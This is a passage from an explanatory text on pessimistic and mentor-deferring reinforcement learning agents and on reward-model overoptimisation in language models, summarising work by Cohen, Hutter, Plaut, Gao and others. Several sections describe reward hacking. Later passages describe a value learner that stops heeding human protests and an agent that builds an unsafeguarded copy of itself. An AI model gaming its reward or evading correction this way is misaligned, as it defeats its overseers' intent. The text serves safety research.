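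Driving on the road can't rule out D, because A and D make the same predictions until someone tries the ice. But driving there can rule out B and C, which would raise the weights of A and D to about 0.95 and 0.05. A robot with $\beta = 0.96$ would ignore D at first and include it after B and C are ruled out, so ordinary experience can make an agent more careful about an action it has never tried.

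Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent also needs a way to learn about good options. Before each action, it randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's policy, according to their posterior weights. Let $X$ be the value of that mentor policy in that world, $Y$ the agent's own best worst-case value, and $Z$ a random number, for instance uniform between 0 and 2. The agent defers to the mentor if $X > Y + Z$. With that range for $Z$, if $X = 0.70$ and $Y = 0.50$, the agent defers when $Z$ is below 0.20, which happens 10% of the time. It also defers whenever $Y = 0$, which means that every policy ends in disaster in at least one of the models kept.

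### Why the agent respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent's policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. They don't show how quickly either happens. The comparison also starts from the agent's current state. A robot at the bottom of the lake would only have to do as well as the mentor could from there, so this result doesn't protect it from sinking.

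That protection comes from a separate theorem. Let $E$ be an event that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action, such as "the robot drives onto the ice". For the true world-model $\mu$, the set must also contain a copy $\mu_E$ that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. Model D is such a copy of A. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the copy's prior weight, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

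$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

The mentor may still cause $E$. The proof relies on $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ fitting the data equally well until $E$ happens, which keeps the ratio of their weights fixed. The copy can therefore drop out of the set only if the weight of the true model falls a long way, and the chance that this weight ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$. While the copy remains in the set, any policy that would cause $E$ now has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds a better policy or defers.

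If the weights in the table are the prior weights, $\beta = 0.98$ guarantees only a 33% chance that the robot never drives onto the ice on its own initiative. Raising that guaranteed chance to 99% requires $\beta = 0.9997$. These numbers are the same whether A or D is true.

The designer doesn't have to know what $E$ is, but $1-\beta$ must be small compared with the weight of the model that predicts the danger. A designer who can't identify the danger can't know that weight. A common choice of prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its description. If the model that predicts the danger takes 30 more bits to describe than the true model, its weight is about a billionth of the true model's, and a 99% guarantee requires $1-\beta$ to be below $10^{-11}$.

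Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while at the start, which can make the weight of the true model quite large. This helps if that weight was tiny, but it doesn't change the ratio between the true model's weight and the warning's.

The theorem also implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided a program can recognise such actions. The agent can still outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives ½. However close $\beta$ is to 1, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. It can favour heads because both actions have precedents.

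The guarantees require the true world to be in the agent's set of models. This is a mild assumption if Cohen and Hutter include every world-model that a computer could, in a broad sense, simulate, but then no computer can calculate the posterior weights. The agent is tractable only with a very simple set of models, which may not include one that predicts the danger. If the ice holds in all of the robot's models, even the worst case among them shows no danger, just as an ensemble of straight lines shows no cliff.

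### One very large imagined loss

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect without searching for a worst case. Their agent maximises average value over all its world-models. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the models may also predict a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new action and, according to its models, a lot to lose.

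If model D in the lake example predicts $-L$ for the ice instead of 0, the average value of the ice becomes $0.824 - 0.03L$, which drops below the road's 0.58 once $L$ exceeds about 8.3. If the agent's best average value falls to −1 or lower, a mentor takes over for that step.

The safety theorem for this agent has no probability in it. If

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$ and $C$ is a constant, the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does. Each extra bit doubles the loss required. If $L$ is much larger than this minimum, even one precedent isn't enough, and the agent waits until $E$ has happened many times.

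Ebtekar and Cohen also show that the agent does about as well as the best available mentor during its first $T$ steps, except on a number of steps that grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$. To learn from the mentors, the agent hands them control at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, for stretches that slowly get longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, the mentors still control about 70% of the steps around step one million, and about a quarter around step one billion.

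This agent can't be computed either, and it avoids beneficial new events as firmly as harmful ones. If no mentor can achieve a result and a short program can recognise it, the agent won't achieve it either.

### Why an agent has to ask

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem facing an agent without a mentor. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If nothing distinguishes them in advance, the agent can only guess.

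In practice, similar situations often call for similar actions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that this is not enough to avoid catastrophe if the agent asks a mentor for help too rarely. At each step in their setting, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities across all steps. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

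The proof divides the possible inputs into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk and the other carries a small risk, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks the mentor for help 1,000 times. The agent then has no answer for at least 9,000 sections, and it picks the wrong action in them about half the time. If the risk of a wrong action peaks at 0.005% in the middle of a section and falls to zero at its borders, the average risk per mistake is 0.0025%. After about 450,000 mistakes, the agent's chance of having survived is roughly one in 80,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

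The general theorem covers any agent whose share of steps spent asking the mentor goes to zero as the number of steps grows. In the worst case, the agent's chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 1, even if the mentor never causes one. This worst case requires a mentor whose policy becomes more intricate as the number of steps grows.

### Asking when nothing similar has come up

Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. The class of policies that brake above some threshold speed has VC dimension 1, because no such policy brakes at the lower of two speeds but not at the higher. A finite VC dimension is enough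 if the inputs aren't too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary can pick the inputs exactly, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement.

They also assume what they call local generalization. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ avoids a catastrophe for input $x$, and let $\pi^m$ be the mentor's policy. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

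$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Here $L$ is a constant that limits how quickly the mentor's advice goes out of date as the input changes. The agent doesn't need to know it. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. Draw a policy from the class, favouring those that have agreed with the mentor's answers.
2. Look up the action that this policy recommends.
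3. Find the most similar earlier input in its memory for which the mentor chose that same action.
4. If that input is too far away, ask the mentor. Otherwise, take the recommended action.

The agent also asks the mentor at random now and then, to keep learning which policies agree with the mentor. The first two steps limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. With $L = 0.5$ and a distance threshold of 0.001, 100 mistakes lower the chance of survival by at most 5 percentage points in total. Plaut and colleagues prove that, with a suitable threshold, both the total added risk and the share of time steps spent asking go to zero as the number of time steps grows.

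In this model, the agent is judged on the inputs it actually receives, even if its own mistakes led to them. The 2025 paper removes this limitation. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned by acting alone from the same start, so an agent that falls into Hell on the first step loses almost the entire reward. The shortfall has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_t \big[r(s_t^m,\pi^m(s_t^m)) - r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))\big]}_{\text{worse states}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_t \big[r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t)) - r(s_t,a_t)\big]}_{\text{worse actions}}$$

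where $s_t^m$ is the state the mentor would have reached and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the agent's own state and action. Plaut and colleagues show that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophes in the earlier sense also keeps this sum small. It is at most $T+1$ times the algorithm's limit on added risk over $T$ steps. Because that limit shrinks toward zero, the average shortfall per step does too.

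In exchange, the agent has to ask many questions. If $n$ numbers describe each state, the upper limits on both the shortfall and the number of questions grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the limit on questions is about 3% of steps for $n = 1$ and 53% for $n = 10$. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial dataset could reduce the number of questions considerably, since their agent otherwise has to cover the whole space by asking.

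### If no mentor is available

An agent may instead be able to decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well for one familiar input, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from that input.

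Suppose the inputs in all $T$ rounds lie at a distance of $T$ from the familiar one. Following the policy could then be worth 1 in every round or $1 - LT$ in every round. A single trial could lose about $LT$, and never trying could forgo a total of $T$. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can make the average loss per round vanish in this case. They give an algorithm that does so when the inputs come from a fixed distribution. It follows the policy only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and stops following it wherever the policy proves harmful. The approach works only where abstaining is safe.

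### Can the mentor handle what the agent hands over?

A human supervisor who vetoes dangerous actions has to recognise them in time. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never carry it out. Their agent relies only on the mentor not causing the disaster, which is a weaker requirement. For example, a mentor who always takes the road protects the robot even if the mentor knows nothing about ice.

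But a mentor who is safe when acting alone may not be safe after the agent has been in control. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor takes over a situation shaped by the earlier actions of other policies. A careful driver who takes over halfway round a bend at 140 km/h is in a situation that careful drivers avoid, and may handle it badly. The agent might also have built a copy of itself without the safeguards, and the mentor might be unable to stop that copy.

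Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the mentor, so their guarantee offers little protection if the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe. They say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

### Which situations are similar?

Suppose the tyres lose their grip on the bend at 100 km/h. The mentor holds the speed at 99 and brakes at 101. An agent that treats these speeds as similar could hold its speed at 101 because the mentor did so at 99. If this changes the chance of avoiding a crash from 1 to 0, $L$ must be at least 0.5 per km/h. With a distance threshold of 2 km/h, the limit on the loss from one mistake is then 1, which guarantees nothing. A smaller threshold helps if the risk rises over some range of speeds, but as with SafeOpt, no finite $L$ can bound a sudden jump.

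Plaut and colleagues discuss a medical version of this problem. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption could fail for a description that includes only size. They reply that a better description would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent only needs to measure distances, not construct the description. But whoever supplies the distances would have to know that the risk jumps at 3 mm, which amounts to knowing where the edge is. They acknowledge that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector for unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

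### When conditions change

Cohen and Hutter point out that in a changing environment, an action the mentor once took may no longer be safe. If the mentor drives onto the ice in January, "drives onto the ice" has a precedent, and the theorem no longer rules out the robot doing so in April. "Drives onto the ice after a week above freezing" is still unprecedented, so the theorem covers it as a separate event. But the model in which this event is dangerous needs a longer description and has a lower prior weight, so $\beta$ must be higher. If the robot has no thermometer, the model would have to specify the date of the thaw, which could take an even longer description.

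Every moment is also new in some respect, but this does not make the agent keep deferring. Some world-model predicts, for example, that all rewards will end at step one million. The weights of all the models add up to 1, so at most 100 such warnings can have a weight of 1% or more, and each one that fails to come true is eliminated. For Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, a moment with a short description is more likely to trigger a handover, so step 1,000,000 is more likely to do so than step 837,412.

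The agent that asks about unfamiliar states has no such protection against a thaw unless temperature is one of the features it compares. If it ignores temperature, it will still treat the mentor's January answer as a close match in April. A designer could delete old answers after a few weeks, but the robot would then have to keep asking about the same lake every winter.

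## Applying pessimism when the reward is learned

The methods so far assume that the recorded rewards are correct, so an agent can only be wrong about how much reward will follow an action. For a task such as answering questions helpfully, nobody can write down a correct reward. Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback instead. People compare pairs of responses, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, so the language model's reward is an estimate.

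An agent can't discover an error in its learned reward by acting. A driver who overestimates the value of a dangerous speed can try it, crash and receive a reward of −1,000, which lowers the estimate. But if a reward model overrates long answers, a language model gets a high score each time it tries one, which reinforces its overestimate. The language model's value estimates may predict these scores perfectly. Only a new judgement from a person can reveal that an answer was poor.

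### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Let $V$ be the true value of a response, $U$ its score on the proxy that stands in for true value, and $X = U - V$ the error. A search for the highest $U$ also finds responses where $X$ is large, even if $X$ averages zero over all responses, and a wider search can find larger errors.

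Random errors alone don't make further search harmful. If the true value $V$ and the error $X$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, a response's true value is on average a fixed share of its score, as in shrinkage. With equal variances, a response that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. The scores are too high, but the highest-scoring response is still the best choice.

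Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this result to argue that a fall in true quality must have another cause. They mainly suspect that optimisation produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps but the reward model still favours it, just as the straight line continued past the edge.

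### True quality rises, then falls

Measuring this effect with people would require a huge number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and used those labels to train and check proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

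They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses and the one with the highest proxy score wins. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method moves from the initial model $\pi_0$, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

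where $y$ runs over the possible responses. If the initial model gives two responses equally often and the new one always gives the first, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. For best-of-$n$ it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 nats for a thousand samples.

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

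$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ 0.25, the gold score for best-of-$n$ would peak at $d = 2$, or about 150 samples, and return to its starting level at $d = 4$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

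Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues also tested a common safeguard, a penalty on the reward proportional to the KL divergence from the initial model. At any given divergence, the gold score was no higher than without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

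New human judgements during training could help more. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts a gain of $\beta d \ln k$. This assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions.

Later research found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality.

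*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) connects the useful amount of optimisation to the amount of data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, performance grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies based on models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Ignoring constant factors, 100,000 comparisons support a budget of about 11.5 nats. Doubling that budget would take ten billion comparisons, so collecting more data of the same kind is an inefficient way to make stronger optimisation safe.

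### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether pessimism could prevent the fall. They trained five proxies on the same data and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

Suppose four reward models give a flawed response a score of 2 and the fifth gives it 7, while all five give a sound response 2.5. The flawed response has the higher mean, 3, but the sound response wins under both pessimistic rules. Taking the lowest score gives the flawed response 2, and subtracting $\lambda = 0.5$ times its variance of 4 from its mean gives it 1, while the sound response scores 2.5 under either rule.

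The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. In some runs, Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels, because human annotators often disagree. With best-of-$n$ and up to 12,500 samples, the gold score never fell when they used either pessimistic rule, but it did fall when they used the mean with noisy labels.

All three rules produced a higher final gold score than a single reward model did, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Since the plain mean also helped, much of the gain probably came from averaging out the errors of individual models.

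In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules alone reduced the fall but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a small weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the weight had to be twenty times larger, and performance suffered.

The five reward models started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random starting values of their output layer and the order of their data. Like an ensemble of value networks, they can therefore make the same mistake, and Coste and colleagues note that taking the lowest score protects only if at least one model does not overestimate. Randomly reversing labels is also a mild test, because annotators who consistently prefer long answers would bias every model in the same direction.

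According to *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles of reward models work better when their members are pretrained separately, and so differ from earlier in training. Their paper's title states that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", the exploitation of errors in a reward.

Pretraining each ensemble member separately takes a lot of computation, and even ordinary ensembles need extra memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* reduces both by giving several output layers one shared network, but those layers will probably also share the network's mistakes.

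### Pessimism in best-of-N selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, developed a pessimistic version of best-of-$N$ that uses only one reward model. The following example shows why the ordinary version can get worse with more samples:

| Kind of response | Share of the model's responses | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mediocre | 89.9% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
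| Flawed | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model is right 99.9% of the time, and a single random response is worth 0.44 on average. The best of 40 is worth about 0.76, because the 40 samples nearly always include a good response and rarely include a flawed one. With 1,000 samples, the chance of at least one flawed response is 63%, and the average value falls to 0.29. With 10,000 samples, the average value is almost zero.

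Huang and colleagues measure how far a policy $\pi$ departs from the initial model by

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

A policy that gives only good responses has $C = 10$, and one that gives only flawed responses has $C = 1{,}000$. If $\varepsilon^2$ is the average squared error of the scores over the initial model's responses, the average error over the new policy's responses is at most $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, so penalising $C$ discourages policies whose scores could be far wrong. In the example $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.001, so the limit is 0.1 for the good responses and 1 for the flawed ones.

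Their method maximises the average score minus $\beta(C-1)/2$, where $\beta$ sets the amount of pessimism. It works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ responses and score them.
2. Give each response the weight $\max\{0, (\hat r - \lambda)/\beta\}$, where $\hat r$ is its score, and choose $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through the responses and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, until one passes.

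With $\beta = 0.03$ in the example, $\lambda$ is about 0.505. The weights are 9.8 for good responses, 16.5 for flawed ones and zero for mediocre ones. The method therefore returns a flawed response about 1.7% of the time, however large $N$ becomes, and the average value is 0.79. With too little pessimism, at $\beta = 0.001$, flawed responses make up 21% of the output. With too much, at $\beta = 0.5$, the average value is 0.47, close to that of a random response.

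A KL penalty gives less protection here because it multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. This grows exponentially with the score, so it favours the flawed responses much more strongly. Even with the best $\beta$, the average value in the example is about 0.70.

Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss much smaller than $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ relative to a policy with coverage $C$, and that their method matches this limit up to a constant factor. Ordinary best-of-$N$ can't always match the limit, even with the ideal $N$. When $C$ is small, its worst-case loss shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 0.046 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. However, the ideal $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which a designer may not know.

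They then tested both methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from a general-knowledge test (MMLU), and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The table gives the percentage gain in accuracy over the initial model, Phi-3-Mini, with $N$ = 8,192. The first number in each cell is for best-of-$N$ and the second for the pessimistic method.

| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
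|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

Pessimism did better in eight of the twelve comparisons and prevented most of the damage from the weakest reward model. Many of the differences are within the margins of error, which are about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 to 6 points for the other tests. The comparison also favours pessimism, since the researchers used the best $\beta$ for each setting but kept $N$ fixed. They suspect the gaps were small because each answer was either right or wrong. In that case, their theory predicts that best-of-$N$ does nearly as well if $N$ is well chosen.

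### Heavy tails and KL penalties

In the example above, the highest possible score was 1. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study scores with no upper limit. They consider reward errors with a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of the error exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. They prove that some policies can then achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying as close as desired to the initial model by KL divergence. The gain in true value can be close to zero.

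Suppose an initial model's responses have an error above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, for large $t$. A new policy makes these responses more frequent but otherwise behaves like the initial model. An error above $t$ averages $1.5t$ under this distribution, so raising the probability of such errors to $10/t$ adds about 15 to the average score:

| Error exceeds | Original probability | New probability | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
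|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 10% | 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.002 |

If $p$ is the new probability and $q$ the old one, the divergence is roughly $p\ln(p/q)$. From the first row to the last, $p$ falls by a factor of 1,000 while the logarithm only roughly doubles, so the divergence approaches zero even though the gain in score stays the same. If the error is independent of true value, the overrated responses are no better than the rest, so the policy gains no true value.

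With a light tail, the penalty works. If the probability of exceeding $t$ were $e^{-t}$, increasing that probability to $10/t$ would add about 10 to the average score and incur a penalty of about 10 nats. The penalty would not fall at higher $t$, because the logarithm in it would grow as fast as $10/t$ shrinks.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit. This can fail when the error depends on true value. In one of their examples, true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Scores are exact except for responses within one standard deviation of average quality, which have a random error with standard deviation 2. Nearly all the very highest scores belong to responses from this middle group, even though the errors average zero at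 every level of quality.

To see how real reward models behave, they examined one based on Pythia 1.4B and another called Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the units of text a language model handles), and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The distributions of scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random text, which were ambiguous.

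Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also used an optimisation method to search for texts that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for the language model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only 0.026 while moving 13.35 nats from the initial model. Best-of-$n$ would need about 1.7 million samples to move that far.

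This is evidence against heavy tails in these two reward models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the fall that Gao and colleagues measured probably came from dependence between error and true value. They also note that their theorem shows only that the bad policies exist, not that training will find them.

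A designer can rule out a heavy tail by capping the reward, but a cap can also hide how bad a crash is, as the limits in pessimistic value iteration can. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about a stock-trading agent, which would stop accounting for huge losses if its reward were capped.

### The geometry of a wrong reward

A proxy can also lead an agent astray without random errors or heavy tails. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* using a policy's occupancy measure $\eta^\pi$. Like $d^\pi$ in the coverage ratio, it measures how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps weighted less. The expected return is the sum of $\eta^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$ over all states and actions. Each policy is therefore a point in space, and each reward function gives the direction in which the return increases. The possible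 points form a solid shape with flat sides, because the agent can't take every action all the time.

Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true return rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a side of the shape and has to move along it. Moving in this new direction still raises the proxy return, but it may lower the true return.

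Suppose the proxy points straight up, and the true reward points 60° to the right of it. At first, each unit of movement adds 1 to the proxy return and 0.5 to the true return. The policy then reaches a side that slopes up and to the left, where each unit adds 0.6 to the proxy return but lowers the true return by 0.39.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for such falls in small environments, including gridworlds, cliff walks and randomly generated tasks, with proxies at various angles to the true reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

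The first remedy is to stop early. The designer supplies an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops as soon as the gain in proxy return per unit of movement falls below $\sin\theta$, with the proxy scaled to length 1. Beyond that point, the return under at least one reward function within the allowed angle would start to fall. At $\theta = 60°$ the threshold is 0.87, so training in the example stops at the side. At $\theta = 30°$ it is 0.5, so training continues, because the return is still rising under every reward function within 30° of the proxy.

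Early stopping prevented the true reward from falling in every case tested. But it gave up between 10% and 44% of that reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The true reward would often have kept rising without the early stop.

The second remedy searches all policies for the one with the highest worst-case return. Let $\eta_\parallel$ be the part of the occupancy measure that lies along the proxy's direction and $\eta_\perp$ the part at right angles to it. The best worst-case policy maximises

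$$\eta_\parallel - \tan\theta\,\lVert\eta_\perp\rVert$$

The proxy gives no information about $\eta_\perp$, so this is another penalty for uncertainty. Its weight is 0.58 at 30° and 1.73 at 60°. Both remedies depend on $\theta$, and if the true angle is larger than the assumed one, the fall can be as bad as it would be with neither remedy. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward. Occupancy measures are also hard to estimate in large environments.

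### Uncertainty about the goal itself

A more ambitious proposal applies pessimism to human values as a whole. A value learner is an agent that keeps several hypotheses about what those values are. Suppose it is sure that option A is worth 1. Option B is worth 20 under a hypothesis with 99% probability and −1,000 under one with 1% probability. B has the higher expected value, 9.8, but a pessimistic value learner would count its uncertainty against B and choose A. It could then look for an easy and safe way to find out which hypothesis is right.

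The standard reply is that pessimism doesn't penalize an error that none of the learner's hypotheses includes. A value learner estimates a formal target, which is whatever its designers told it to learn. Its uncertainty covers the gap between its estimate and that target, but not any gap between the target and what people value.

For example, designers might define the target as whatever human brains want most strongly. At first the agent knows little about brains, so it treats a person's protest as evidence of what they want and acts cautiously. After studying brains, it may become nearly certain that giving everyone heroin satisfies the target best. Its penalty for uncertainty then disappears, and it learns nothing new from protests. The agent becomes more dangerous as it learns, because it was cautious only while it was unsure what would satisfy the target and never doubted that the target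 was right.

Designers could make the uncertainty permanent, but if no evidence can reduce it, a person shouting "stop" can't change the agent's beliefs either. They could also include such a wide range of possible values that every action looks bad under at least one of them. The agent might then never act, and its operators would be tempted to switch off the caution for cases that seem safe. If they misjudged which cases were safe, the agent's search could again select overrated options.

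How much this matters depends on the size of the gap and the strength of the search. A shopper who picks apples by colour is also optimising a proxy, but risks only a bland apple. Critics of the argument add that a weaker search exploits fewer errors, and that people can correct an agent whose mistakes develop slowly. Neither safeguard helps much if the first serious mistake is irreversible.

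## Setting the amount of pessimism and testing the result

Every pessimistic method has a setting for how cautious it is, such as the multiple of the standard error that a lower confidence bound subtracts. Near a catastrophic boundary, it is dangerous to choose this setting by training a policy with each of several values, running them all and keeping the best, because a policy trained with too little pessimism may cause a catastrophe when it is run.

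Much research on offline learning avoids this problem because its "real" environment is a simulation. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, tuned their algorithm by running its policies in the true environment, and they describe this as common practice. They also tested a penalty on imagined rewards, equal to $\lambda$ times a step's uncertainty divided by the average uncertainty in the data. The table gives the average scores:

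| Tasks | $\lambda=0$ | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping, D4RL data | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Running and hopping, NeoRL data | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Handling objects | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The other settings were tuned without a penalty, so the comparison favours $\lambda = 0$. The penalty's effect also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On one hopping-robot dataset, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, but the datasets that gained most each needed a different $\lambda$.

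A designer who can't test freely has to combine weaker methods. The designer can calculate a starting level of pessimism, check it against recorded data and simulators, which can reveal a bad choice, and then use a staged release to test what those checks couldn't cover.

### Starting from a stated confidence level

Suppose a designer accepts a probability $\delta$ that at least one of $m$ lower bounds lies above the true value. If the errors are normal, a sufficient penalty is

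$$k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{m}\right)$$

standard errors, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. At $\delta = 5\%$, $k$ is 1.64 for one option, 2.81 for twenty, 3.89 for a thousand and 5.33 for a million. A much wider search therefore needs only a moderately larger penalty.

The choice of $\delta$ should reflect the possible loss. If a failed bound could lead to a crash worth −1,000, a $\delta$ of 5% allows an expected loss of up to 50. Keeping that loss to at most 1 requires a $\delta$ of at most 0.1%, which means a $k$ of at least 3.89 for twenty options.

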